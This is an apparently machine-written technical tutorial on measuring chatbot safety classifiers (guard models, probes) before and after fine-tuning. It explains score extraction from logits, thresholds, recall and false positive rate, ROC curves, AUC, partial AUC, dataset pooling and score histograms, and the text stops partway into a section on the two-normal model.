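# Evaluating a safety classifier before and after fine-tuning

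## What does a safety classifier output, and what does fine-tuning change?

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harmfulness so that a system can block the text, flag it or send it to a human reviewer. Chatbot developers run these classifiers on users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats prompt classification and response classification as separate tasks, on the grounds that users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly supply them.

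A ready-made classifier rarely fits the policy and traffic of the organization that adopts it, so teams often train it further on their own labelled examples. The classifier outputs a number, and a person picks the cut-off. Counting the old and new versions' mistakes on the same labelled texts therefore isn't enough to show whether the extra training helped. Training can shift the numbers in a way that looks like an improvement, when moving the old version's cut-off would have had the same effect.

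### Guard models, small classifiers and probes

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to reply with a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard, an early example, is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It takes a list of harm categories with guidelines for each, then the conversation to judge. It replies "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories. Google's guard, described in *ShieldGemma* (2024), replies "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text breaks a stated rule. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard from Alibaba's Qwen team that adds a third label, "controversial", and a variant that scores each token as the chatbot produces it instead of writing a verdict. The guard in *FlexGuard* (2026) writes a numeric risk score.

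Small text classifiers compute a score for each label directly instead of generating text. An encoder (a network that turns a text into a list of numbers) feeds an output layer with one row of weights per label. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), that layer has two rows, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and a softmax function turns the two raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. These classifiers can be much smaller than other guard models. The encoder in *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, has 0.3 billion parameters, while the guard models it is compared with have 7 to 27 billion.

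A probe is a small classifier that takes the chatbot's internal activations as input instead of the text. While a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector of activations for every token. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, average one layer's vectors over the tokens, standardise the result to get $z(x)$, and compute the score $s(x) = w^{\top}z(x) + b$. They fit the weights $w$ and intercept $b$ on 3,200 labelled prompts. Probes need little extra computation because, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) points out, the chat model has to compute the activations anyway.

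### How to get a score out of a guard model

Probes and small classifiers output a number directly. A guard model outputs words, so its score takes one more step.

Before a language model emits a token, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. To score a text, one takes the logits at the position of the verdict, keeps only those for "safe" and "unsafe", and applies a softmax to that pair. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write the result as

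$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

where $z$ is the logit. Suppose "unsafe" has a logit of 3.0 and "safe" a logit of 2.0. Then $e^{3} \approx 20.1$ and $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, and the score is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. Logits of 13.0 and 12.0 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, use that difference itself as the score for Llama Guard 3, in the form log P(unsafe) − log P(safe). It has no upper or lower limit, but it puts texts in exactly the same order as the probability does.

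Keeping only two tokens discards the probability of every other token. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.060, "safe" 0.022, and all other tokens 0.918, the formula still returns 0.73, even though the model would most likely have written something other than a verdict. This is a real risk when the original model has had little training on the verdict format. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the two-token score but keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control, which seems sensible.

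The position at which one reads the probability of "unsafe" also matters. In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) had to skip the newlines at the start of Llama Guard's reply before reading it. Qwen3Guard's reply opens with the word "Safety:" and puts the label after it, but the label is still a token, so one can read the logits there instead of at the first position. Wang and Li, who develop a competing guard, therefore seem to overstate the problem when they conclude from this format that nobody can set a threshold on Qwen3Guard's output.

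The problem is worse for a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the guard scores it, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of such a guard's scores were at zero or one. Moving the threshold therefore changes almost none of the verdicts. A score of 0.73 also doesn't reliably mean a 73% chance of harm, because *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that existing guard models tend to be overconfident.

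### From a score to a decision

The threshold is the score at or above which the system flags a text. With a threshold of 0.5 the example above, at 0.73, gets flagged, and with a threshold of 0.8 it passes. Each decision then ends in one of four ways, depending on whether the text really was harmful. Here are invented counts for 1,000 labelled texts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful texts | 150 hits | 50 misses |
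| 800 harmless texts | 40 false alarms | 760 correct passes |

The standard rates all come from these four cells:

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags: 150 / 200 = 0.75.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 40 / 800 = 0.05.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful: 150 / 190 ≈ 0.79.
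- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.77.
- Prevalence is the share of harmful texts in the whole set: 200 / 1,000 = 0.20.

Recall and FPR are each calculated from one row of the table, so the mix of harmful and harmless texts does not affect them. Precision and F1 combine the rows, so they can change with the mix even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall and FPR, runs on live traffic where only 1% of texts are harmful. Out of 100,000 texts, it catches 750 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raises 4,950 false alarms among the 99,000 harmless ones. Precision drops to 0.13 and F1 to 0.22.

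This makes F1 awkward for comparing models, though most published comparisons use it. For instance, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) compares a 12.6-million-parameter probe with 7-billion-parameter guard models on BeaverTails, a public set of labelled prompts and responses. It reports an F1 of 82.7% for the probe and 84.4% for the guard model WildGuard. Two classifiers can reach nearly the same F1 with quite different mixtures of misses and false alarms, so it helps to treat recall and FPR as a pair, called the operating point, which changes with the threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) specifies two thresholds for a single classifier of Bangla prompts. Its experiments use a refusal threshold of 0.43, and it gives a threshold of 0.35 for deployments where higher recall is preferred.

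### Fine-tuning, and what counts as "before"

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on labelled examples. For each batch, the training procedure computes a loss, which is larger the further the model's outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

Large models have billions of weights, and many teams therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the old weights alone and trains a small correction. A weight matrix $W$ of size $m \times n$ becomes

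$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

where $A$ is $m \times r$, $B$ is $r \times n$, $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant, and the rank $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32 (the rank Elesedy and colleagues chose), that means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They also start $B$ at zero. The correction is then zero at the first step, and the adapted layers compute exactly what the old ones did. A convenient side effect is that switching the adapter off brings the old layers back, so both versions can run from one copy of the weights.

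A guard model has been through several rounds of training by the time anyone evaluates it, so an evaluation needs to specify which round "before" refers to. Pre-training on large amounts of text produced Llama 2, and fine-tuning on labelled conversations turned that into Llama Guard. A company may then fine-tune Llama Guard again on its own data. In an evaluation of that last round, "before training" means Llama Guard as the company received it, not Llama 2. Some set-ups have no useful "before" scores. Elesedy and colleagues put a new output layer with random weights on a chat model, so that layer's scores before training are noise.

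A probe-based classifier has two parts that can be trained, the probe and the language model whose activations it reads. Fine-tuning the language model changes those activations, and therefore the scores, even if the probe stays the same.

Labelled data has three uses, and each needs its own split. The training split supplies the examples that change the weights. The validation split (some papers call it the development split) is used to choose when to stop training, which settings to keep and where to put the threshold. The test split is used only for the final measurement. Elesedy and colleagues, working with BeaverTails-30k, used 24,672 examples for training, 2,514 for validation and 3,021 for testing. They trained for 30 passes over the data, saved the model after each pass, and kept the version that did best on the validation split. That version's validation score is biased upward because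 it is the highest of 30 noisy scores. A test split that played no part in the choice avoids this bias.

### A change of ranking and a shift of scores

Fine-tuning can change how a classifier ranks texts, so that harmful texts score higher than harmless ones that used to outscore them. It can also move all the scores up or down without changing the ranking.

Four invented texts are enough to see the difference. The scores are logit differences, and the threshold is 0.

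| Text | Original model | After a shift of +1.5 | After a reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| B, harmful | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, harmless | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| D, harmless | −3.0 | −1.5 | −3.0 |

The original model flags only A, for a recall of one half and an FPR of zero. Both fine-tuned versions flag A and B, which doubles recall. The shifted version also flags C, but the original model would make the same decisions with its threshold at −1.5. Adding a constant $c$ to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from $T$ to $T - c$. The reordered version flags A and B but not C, which no threshold on the original scores can do, because the original model scores C higher than B. Stretching or squeezing the scores without changing the order of the texts is also equivalent to changing the threshold.

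A shift is easy to cause by accident. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a well-fitted classifier learns are a sum of two terms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(x\mid\text{safe})} + \log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

The last term depends only on the proportions of the training data and is the same for every text $x$. Doubling the number of safe examples lowers it by log 2, about 0.69, so a text that scored 0.60 now scores 0.43 and falls below a threshold of 0.5. The Qwen team saw a similar effect in preliminary experiments. When they doubled the share of safe examples in a balanced training set, the model became more permissive and moved some borderline texts from "unsafe" to "safe". This is the direction the formula predicts, but they give no measure of ranking for that experiment, so we can't be sure that the change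 was purely a shift.

Recall can change a lot while a classifier's ranking of harmful texts above harmless ones barely changes. The clearest measurements of this come from Shire and Kim, who kept a probe and its threshold fixed and replaced the underlying language model with an updated release. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, recall on a set of harmful prompts rose from 0.396 to 0.791. The AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful text outscores a random harmless one, fell slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911. The extra recall came from higher scores overall, which also raised the false positive rate from about 1% to about 15%. An update from one instruction-tuned Mistral release to the next cut recall from 0.738 to 0.365, again with hardly any change in AUC. Shire and Kim didn't retrain the probe in either case, so these are not before-and-after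 tests of a fine-tuned classifier.

Mishra and colleagues also object to comparing monitors that are each set at their own threshold. Any monitor catches more by flagging more, so the comparison "confounds ranking with calibration". *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), therefore reports changes in AUC separately from changes in recall at the chosen threshold.

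The two changes often occur together. On the BeaverTails test split, the largest classifier of Elesedy and colleagues had a recall of 0.88 and an FPR of 0.15, while Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters had a recall of 0.52 and an FPR of 0.03. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking across all thresholds, was also higher for the first classifier, at 0.95 against 0.89. It therefore ranked this data better, as one might expect of a classifier trained on BeaverTails. But some of the 36 points of extra recall came from flagging texts more readily, which also meant flagging five times as many harmless ones, and the published figures aren't enough to work out how many of the points came from this.

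## How is a ROC curve built, and what does its area measure?

To tell whether a classifier ranks better or just flags more, we need its recall and false positive rate (FPR) at every threshold, not only the one in use. A ROC curve plots these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from the radar engineers who developed the method during the Second World War. The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses the plot into one number between 0 and 1. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which tests several small prompt classifiers, reports an AUC of 0.990 for the best two. How good that is for a filter depends on where along the curve the missing 0.010 of area lies.

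### Two curves from ten texts

Suppose both versions of a classifier have scored the same ten invented texts, five harmful and five harmless:

| | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.49, 0.42, 0.35, 0.25, 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.93, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.60, 0.08, 0.03, 0.01 |

The curve starts with a threshold above the highest score, where the classifier flags nothing and recall and the FPR are both zero. The threshold then drops to each score in turn, from highest to lowest, and each step gives a new point on the curve. Each newly flagged harmful text raises recall by one fifth and moves the curve up. Each newly flagged harmless text raises the FPR by one fifth and moves the curve to the right.

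| Texts flagged | Original: newest text | FPR | Recall | Fine-tuned: newest text | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.62, harmful | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.99, harmful | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.55, harmful | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.98, harmful | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.49, harmless | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.97, harmful | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.48, harmful | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95, harmless | 0.2 | 0.6 |
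| 5 | 0.42, harmless | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.93, harmful | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.40, harmful | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.70, harmful | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.35, harmless | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60, harmless | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.30, harmful | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.08, harmless | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.25, harmless | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.03, harmless | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.10, harmless | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01, harmless | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The fine-tuned model catches all five harmful texts with one false alarm, while the original model must raise three to catch them all. The fine-tuned curve is at least as high as the original one at every FPR. Real comparisons are often less clear-cut, because two curves can cross.

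A perfect classifier's curve goes straight up to a recall of 1 and then straight across, so its area is 1. Scores unrelated to harm give a curve close to the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

Each harmless text adds a column 0.2 wide to the area. For the original model the columns have heights of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, which add up to 3.8, so the area is 3.8 × 0.2 = 0.76. For the fine-tuned model the heights are 0.6, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, so the area is 0.92.

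### The area as a count of pairs

The height of each column is the recall when the threshold reaches that column's harmless text, which is the share of harmful texts that score higher than it. The area is the average of this share over all the harmless texts, so it equals the share of all harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful text scores higher.

Five harmful and five harmless texts make 25 pairs. In the original model, the harmful texts at 0.62 and 0.55 each outscore all five harmless texts, the one at 0.48 outscores four, the one at 0.40 outscores three, and the one at 0.30 outscores two. The harmful text therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, or 0.76. In the fine-tuned model, the three highest-scoring harmful texts outscore all five harmless texts, and the other two outscore all but the harmless text at 0.95, so the harmful text scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, or 0.92.

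With $n_1$ harmful texts scoring $x_i$ and $n_0$ harmless texts scoring $y_j$, the general formula is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\psi(x_i, y_j)$$

where $\psi$ is 1 if $x_i > y_j$, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call the double sum the Mann–Whitney U statistic. Bamber proved in 1975 that it gives the same answer as measuring the area with the trapezoidal rule, a result that *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) uses to evaluate predictions about students.

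When a harmful and a harmless text have the same score, the threshold reaches both at once, so recall and FPR rise together and the curve needs a convention for the path between the two points. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) describes the usual one, which is to join the points with a straight diagonal line. If the original model had given the harmless text at 0.49 a score of 0.48, it would tie with the harmful text at 0.48. The column under the diagonal would then have an average height of 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the area would rise to 0.78. Counting the tied pair as half gives the same area, 19.5/25.

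An evaluation script can also create ties by rounding scores before saving them. At two decimals, 0.996 and 0.999 both become 1.00. Fine-tuned models often push scores towards 0 and 1, so rounding may affect the fine-tuned model's AUC more than the original's. Saving the logit difference instead of the probability mostly avoids the problem.

### What does and doesn't change the AUC

The pair count depends only on the order of the scores, not their exact values, as *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) notes in its definition of AUC. Squaring the original model's scores turns 0.49 and 0.48 into about 0.24 and 0.23, but every text keeps its rank, so the threshold passes the ten texts in the same order and traces the same curve. Adding a constant to every logit, or making any other change that keeps the order, also leaves the curve unchanged.

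In the earlier example of four texts, the original model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. After the shift of +1.5, the AUC is still 0.75, even though recall at the fixed threshold has doubled. After the reordering, it is 1.0. A rise in AUC on the same texts therefore can't come from a shift alone, which is the main reason to use AUC in a before-and-after comparison. An unchanged AUC is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have corrected the order of some pairs and reversed as many others. A high AUC also doesn't mean that the threshold in use is sensible. A classifier that gives every harmless text 0.8 and every harmful text 0.9 has an AUC of 1.0 but flags every text at a threshold of 0.5.

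Prevalence affects neither recall nor FPR, so it doesn't affect the AUC. If the test data contained ten copies of each harmless text, there would be 250 pairs and 190 wins, and the AUC would still be 0.76. The test set must contain both harmful and harmless texts, though, because otherwise there are no pairs and the AUC is undefined.

This holds only while the kind of harmless text stays the same. Replacing easy harmless texts with hard ones can change the AUC considerably. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on prompts from AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions. ShieldGemma's AUC was 0.997 when the harmless texts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, but 0.856 when they were prompts from XSTest that superficially resemble harmful ones.

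### The left edge of the curve

Most of the texts a chatbot's filter checks are harmless. In the earlier example of live traffic, with 100,000 texts of which 1% are harmful, an FPR of 10% means 9,900 false alarms, against at most 1,000 hits. An FPR of 1% means 990 false alarms, and 0.1% means 99. Few operators would accept an FPR of 10%, so the nine tenths of the plot to the right of that point covers thresholds that most would never use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% for this reason, noting that even modest false positive rates may make a safeguard unusable.

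The region where the FPR is below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the full AUC, because it is 0.01 wide and at most 1 high. A classifier that ranks 1% of harmless texts above every harmful one, and everything else perfectly, has an AUC of 0.99 but catches no harmful texts at any FPR below 1%. *Reflex-Guard*'s best classifier has the same AUC and is surely better than that, with a recall of 95.9% at its chosen threshold. But its accuracy, precision and recall together imply an FPR of roughly 5% at that threshold, so these figures don't determine its recall at an FPR of 1%.

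Two measures concentrate on the left edge:

- **Recall at a fixed FPR** is the height of the curve at one chosen place, such as an FPR of 1%. In the ten-text example, recall at an FPR of 0.2 is 0.6 for the original model and 1.0 for the fine-tuned one.
- **Partial AUC** is the area under the curve up to a chosen FPR. Up to 0.2, the original model's partial AUC is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing by the width of the strip turns these into 0.4 and 0.6, the average recall over that range.

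Recall at a fixed FPR is easier to explain to whoever runs the filter because it describes an operating point they could choose. Partial AUC depends less on a single point on the curve, but it also includes performance at stricter thresholds, and which classifier scores higher can change with the chosen FPR cut-off.

Llorente-Saguer's measurements show that a classifier can have a high AUC but low recall at the left edge of the ROC curve, where the FPR is low. On a set of 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, WildGuard had an AUC of 0.998 and a recall of 0.996 at 1% FPR, and Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters had 0.994 and 0.932. ShieldGemma had an AUC of 0.939, but its recall at 1% FPR was only 0.304. One percent of 750 prompts is seven or eight, and a third of the harmless prompts came from XSTest, so a handful of high-scoring XSTest prompts probably determined the threshold for the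 whole set. When the harmless prompts came only from Alpaca, ShieldGemma's recall at 1% FPR was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the source of the harmful prompts.

The same work offers a second argument, which seems weaker. It compares two ways of fitting a probe, with average AUCs of 0.975 and 0.982 and recalls at 1% FPR of 0.706 and 0.797. It stresses that the gap in recall is more than ten times the gap in AUC. But when AUC is close to 1, a small difference in AUC is a large share of the remaining errors. The better method misranks 28% fewer pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and misses 31% fewer harmful prompts at 1% FPR, so the relative reduction in errors is nearly the same on both measures.

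### How one guard's developers reported their curves

A fairly complete example comes from *Granite Guardian* (2024), which introduced IBM's guard models. The models and their rivals have since aged, and the results are of interest now for the way they were laid out. The developers plotted ROC curves for their 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter guards next to several versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. They took the score from the first token of the answer, adding up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" and "No" among the 20 likeliest tokens. The test data was a pool of public benchmarks containing both prompts and responses. Besides the full AUC, they gave recall and partial AUC at three FPRs:

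| | Full AUC | Recall at 10% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.871 | 0.676 | 0.290 | 0.072 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.648 | 0.320 | 0.033 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.782 | 0.504 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.399 | 0.191 | 0.049 |

The larger Granite model has a clearly higher full AUC than Llama Guard 3, but Llama Guard 3 catches more harmful texts at 1% FPR and has a slightly higher partial AUC up to 10% FPR (0.521 against 0.515). The area under that part of the curve can be at most 0.1, so the developers must have divided it by 0.1, the width of the FPR range. The larger Granite model catches more at 0.1% FPR, but the benchmarks contain only about 6,700 harmless texts, so that rate corresponds to about seven false positives. *Granite Guardian* describes both of its models as strong at low FPRs. That is hard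 to accept for the smaller one, whose recall of 0.021 at 0.1% FPR is the lowest of the nine models compared.

Llama Guard 3's recall at 1% FPR is 0.932 in one set of results and 0.320 in the other. The first evaluation used short, cleanly written prompts. The second included real user messages and chatbot responses, which are presumably much harder to judge. Recall at 1% FPR therefore means little without a description of the texts used, and we can measure a gain from fine-tuning only by testing both versions on the same texts.

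### Guards that give only a verdict

Both the ROC curve and its area require a score for every text. A guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", for instance through a service that hides token probabilities, has only one operating point. With a threshold of 0.5, the original model in the ten-text example has a recall of 0.4 and an FPR of 0, and the fine-tuned model has a recall of 1.0 and an FPR of 0.4. An evaluator who keeps only these verdicts can know only that one point on each model's curve.

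Software will still report an area. It joins the point to the bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines. Under the first line is a triangle with area TPR × FPR / 2, and under the second is a trapezoid with area (1 − FPR)(1 + TPR) / 2. They add up to

$$\frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

which is 0.70 for the original model and 0.80 for the fine-tuned one. The pair count gives the same numbers. The original model flags two harmful texts and no harmless ones, which makes 10 wins and 15 ties, and 17.5/25 = 0.70. Most of the pairs are ties only because the verdicts have discarded the order within each group.

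Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, warns that the straight lines can make this area misleading. It isn't comparable with a full AUC, which is 0.76 for the original model and 0.92 for the fine-tuned one. An evaluator who had scores for the original model but only verdicts for the fine-tuned one would compare 0.76 with 0.80 and conclude that training barely helped. An evaluator with verdicts for the original and scores for the fine-tuned model would compare 0.70 with 0.92 and overestimate the gain. Even comparing 0.70 with 0.80 doesn't show how well the two models rank examples, because the single-point area depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, the original model's area is 0.60 instead of 0.70.

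Mixing single-point areas with full AUCs can change how published models rank. The recall and precision of Granite Guardian 8B's verdicts, combined with the sizes of its benchmarks, imply an FPR of about 0.14 at a recall of 0.735. This gives a single-point area of about 0.80, well below the model's full AUC of 0.871. Llama Guard 3 has a full AUC of 0.826, so comparing that with Granite Guardian's single-point area would wrongly rank Llama Guard 3 higher.

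The best remedy is to get scores from the token probabilities, as *TWGuard* (2026) does to compare a fine-tuned guard with the model it started from. When only one system has scores, it makes sense to read its curve at the other system's FPR. The original model's verdicts catch 40% of harmful texts with no false alarms, and the fine-tuned model's curve reaches 60% at the same FPR. Mishra and colleagues use much the same method to compare monitors with a chat model's own refusals, which are also yes-or-no decisions. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refused, and count the harmful prompts it catches.

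Some classifiers output numeric scores but still have few operating points. Nearly all the scores from the reasoning guard mentioned earlier are at zero or one, so it has in effect a single operating point. *Reflex-Guard* includes a classifier that looks at the five most similar labelled prompts. If each of these has an equal vote, the score can take only six values, and most of the curve consists of straight lines between a few points.

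### One dataset or several

Evaluations usually combine several datasets. One can compute an AUC for each dataset separately, or pool all the texts and count pairs across the whole pool. The results can differ a lot. Say dataset X has a harmful text scored 0.9 and a harmless one scored 0.8, and dataset Y has a harmful text scored 0.3 and a harmless one scored 0.2. Each dataset has an AUC of 1.0. The pool contains four pairs, and the classifier gets one of them wrong because the harmful text from Y scores lower than the harmless text from X, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

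In general, the pooled AUC is a weighted average over all combinations of datasets:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{n_i^{+}\,n_j^{-}}{N^{+}N^{-}}\,A_{ij}$$

Here $n_i^{+}$ is the number of harmful texts in dataset $i$, $n_j^{-}$ is the number of harmless texts in dataset $j$, and $N^{+}$ and $N^{-}$ are the totals. $A_{ij}$ is the share of pairs in which a harmful text from dataset $i$ scores higher than a harmless text from dataset $j$. The terms with $i = j$ are the per-dataset AUCs, and they make up a small part of the sum when there are many datasets.

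The smaller Granite model shows the effect on real data. On the eight benchmarks that have both harmful and harmless texts, its AUC is between 0.832 and 0.974. Its pooled AUC is 0.782, lower than on any of the eight. The pool also contains two benchmarks with only harmful texts, which have no AUC of their own but add pairs with harmless texts from other benchmarks. If the pool is all the listed benchmarks together, only about 16% of its pairs come from within one benchmark. The published figures then imply that the model scored the harmful text higher in about 86% of those pairs and about 77% of the rest.

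Pooling can also change which model looks better. Llama Guard 3 8B has a pooled AUC of 0.826, well above the smaller Granite model's. But when the benchmarks are scored separately, the Granite model is ahead on five, level on one and behind on two.

Both the pooled AUC and the separate AUCs are valid. A filter with one threshold for all its traffic needs scores that mean the same thing across different kinds of text. The pooled AUC reflects this, though only for the mixture of texts the benchmark builders chose. A team that sets separate thresholds for, say, prompts and responses has little use for pairs that compare a prompt with a response. A before-and-after comparison needs both figures, because fine-tuning can raise the pooled AUC without improving the order within any dataset. For example, if training added 0.55 to both scores in dataset Y, raising them to 0.85 and 0.75, the pooled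 AUC would rise from 0.75 to 1.0, but the two separate AUCs would not change.

The pooled AUC can also overstate how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless texts within each dataset. For example, one dataset might have 90 harmful and 10 harmless texts, and another 10 harmful and 90 harmless. A classifier that recognises only which dataset a text comes from, and scores every text in the first above every text in the second, would have an AUC of 0.5 on each dataset but a pooled AUC of 0.90.

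In the extreme case, all the harmful texts in a test set come from one source and all the harmless texts come from another, so every pair contains texts from different datasets. Llorente-Saguer found this problem with AdvBench and Alpaca. The AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and the Alpaca prompts almost never do, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark had an AUC above 0.99. He removed the punctuation before measuring anything.

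## What do score histograms show that a ROC curve hides?

A ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. In the ten-text example, the original model's scores run from 0.10 to 0.62 and the fine-tuned model's from 0.01 to 0.99, but you couldn't tell that from the curves. A histogram divides the scores into ranges and draws a bar for the share of texts in each. It shows where the texts lie relative to the threshold in use, and whether recall changed because a whole class of texts moved or because a few crossed the threshold.

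### How to draw comparable histograms

A before-and-after comparison needs four histograms, one for the harmful texts and one for the harmless texts from each model. Both models should score the same test texts, and all four histograms should use the same bins (score ranges). Plotting software usually picks bins to fit the data, which can make two models with similar scores look different. Stacking the plots with a shared horizontal axis and marking the threshold with a vertical line makes them easier to compare.

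Each class needs its own normalisation, with every bar divided by the number of texts in that class. With raw counts, 200 harmful texts would be barely visible next to 19,800 harmless ones. But after normalisation, the relative heights of the bars no longer show precision. If 1% of texts are harmful, a bin where the harmful bar is ten times as tall as the harmless one still contains about ten harmless texts for every harmful one.

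Fine-tuned classifiers often give scores very close to 0 or 1. In a histogram with twenty equal bins, scores of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 all fall into the last bin, although the odds increase by a factor of about ten from each score to the next. Plotting the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), separates them into 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses this axis to make the tails of its distributions visible. For a guard model's two-token score, the log-odds is the logit difference described earlier.

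The vertical axis has a similar problem. Of 5,000 harmless texts, only 50 score above the threshold that gives an FPR of 1%. If those 50 are spread evenly over ten bins and the tallest bar in the plot holds 1,000 texts, each of the ten bars is 1/200 the height of the tallest, too short to see. A logarithmic count axis makes them visible, but the areas of the bars then no longer correspond to shares of texts, so it's worth drawing the linear version as well.

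Histograms don't show which text got which score. If two harmful texts swap scores during fine-tuning, the histogram stays the same. A scatter plot of each text's new score against its old one shows these changes.

### Each ROC point is a pair of tail areas

Take any threshold on the horizontal axis. The area of the harmful histogram at or to the right of it is the recall, and the same area of the harmless histogram is the FPR. Here are invented histograms with five bins:

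| Log-odds | Share of harmless texts | Share of harmful texts | FPR at the bin's lower edge | Recall at the bin's lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and above | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| −2 to 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Below −2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns are running totals of the two before them, and plotting one against the other gives the ROC curve. The curve's slope across a bin is the ratio of that bin's two bars. The slope is 40 between log-odds of 2 and 4, and a third between −2 and 0.

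Binned areas are good enough for reading a plot, but the rates in a report should come from counting raw scores. Recall and FPR change in steps as the threshold passes each text's score, so interpolating between two thresholds can give a badly wrong rate. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found this problem in the public code of a guardrail for AI agents, which interpolated when the requested threshold was missing. For a decision stump, a classifier with a single cut-off, the code reported an FPR of 0.500 at a threshold of 0.5, while direct counting gave 23 out of 1,500, or 0.015. The stump presumably gave only two distinct scores, with 0.5 about halfway between them. Direct counting changed the FPR in 19 of the 21 configurations. The error affected only the rates at a fixed threshold, so a correct AUC would not have revealed it.

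### The two-normal model

A simple model helps to show how far apart two histograms have to be. Suppose the harmless texts' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the harmful texts' scores follow one with the same spread and mean $d$. Take a random harmful score minus a random harmless one. This difference is also normal, with mean $d$ and variance 2, and the AUC is the chance that it is positive:

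$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

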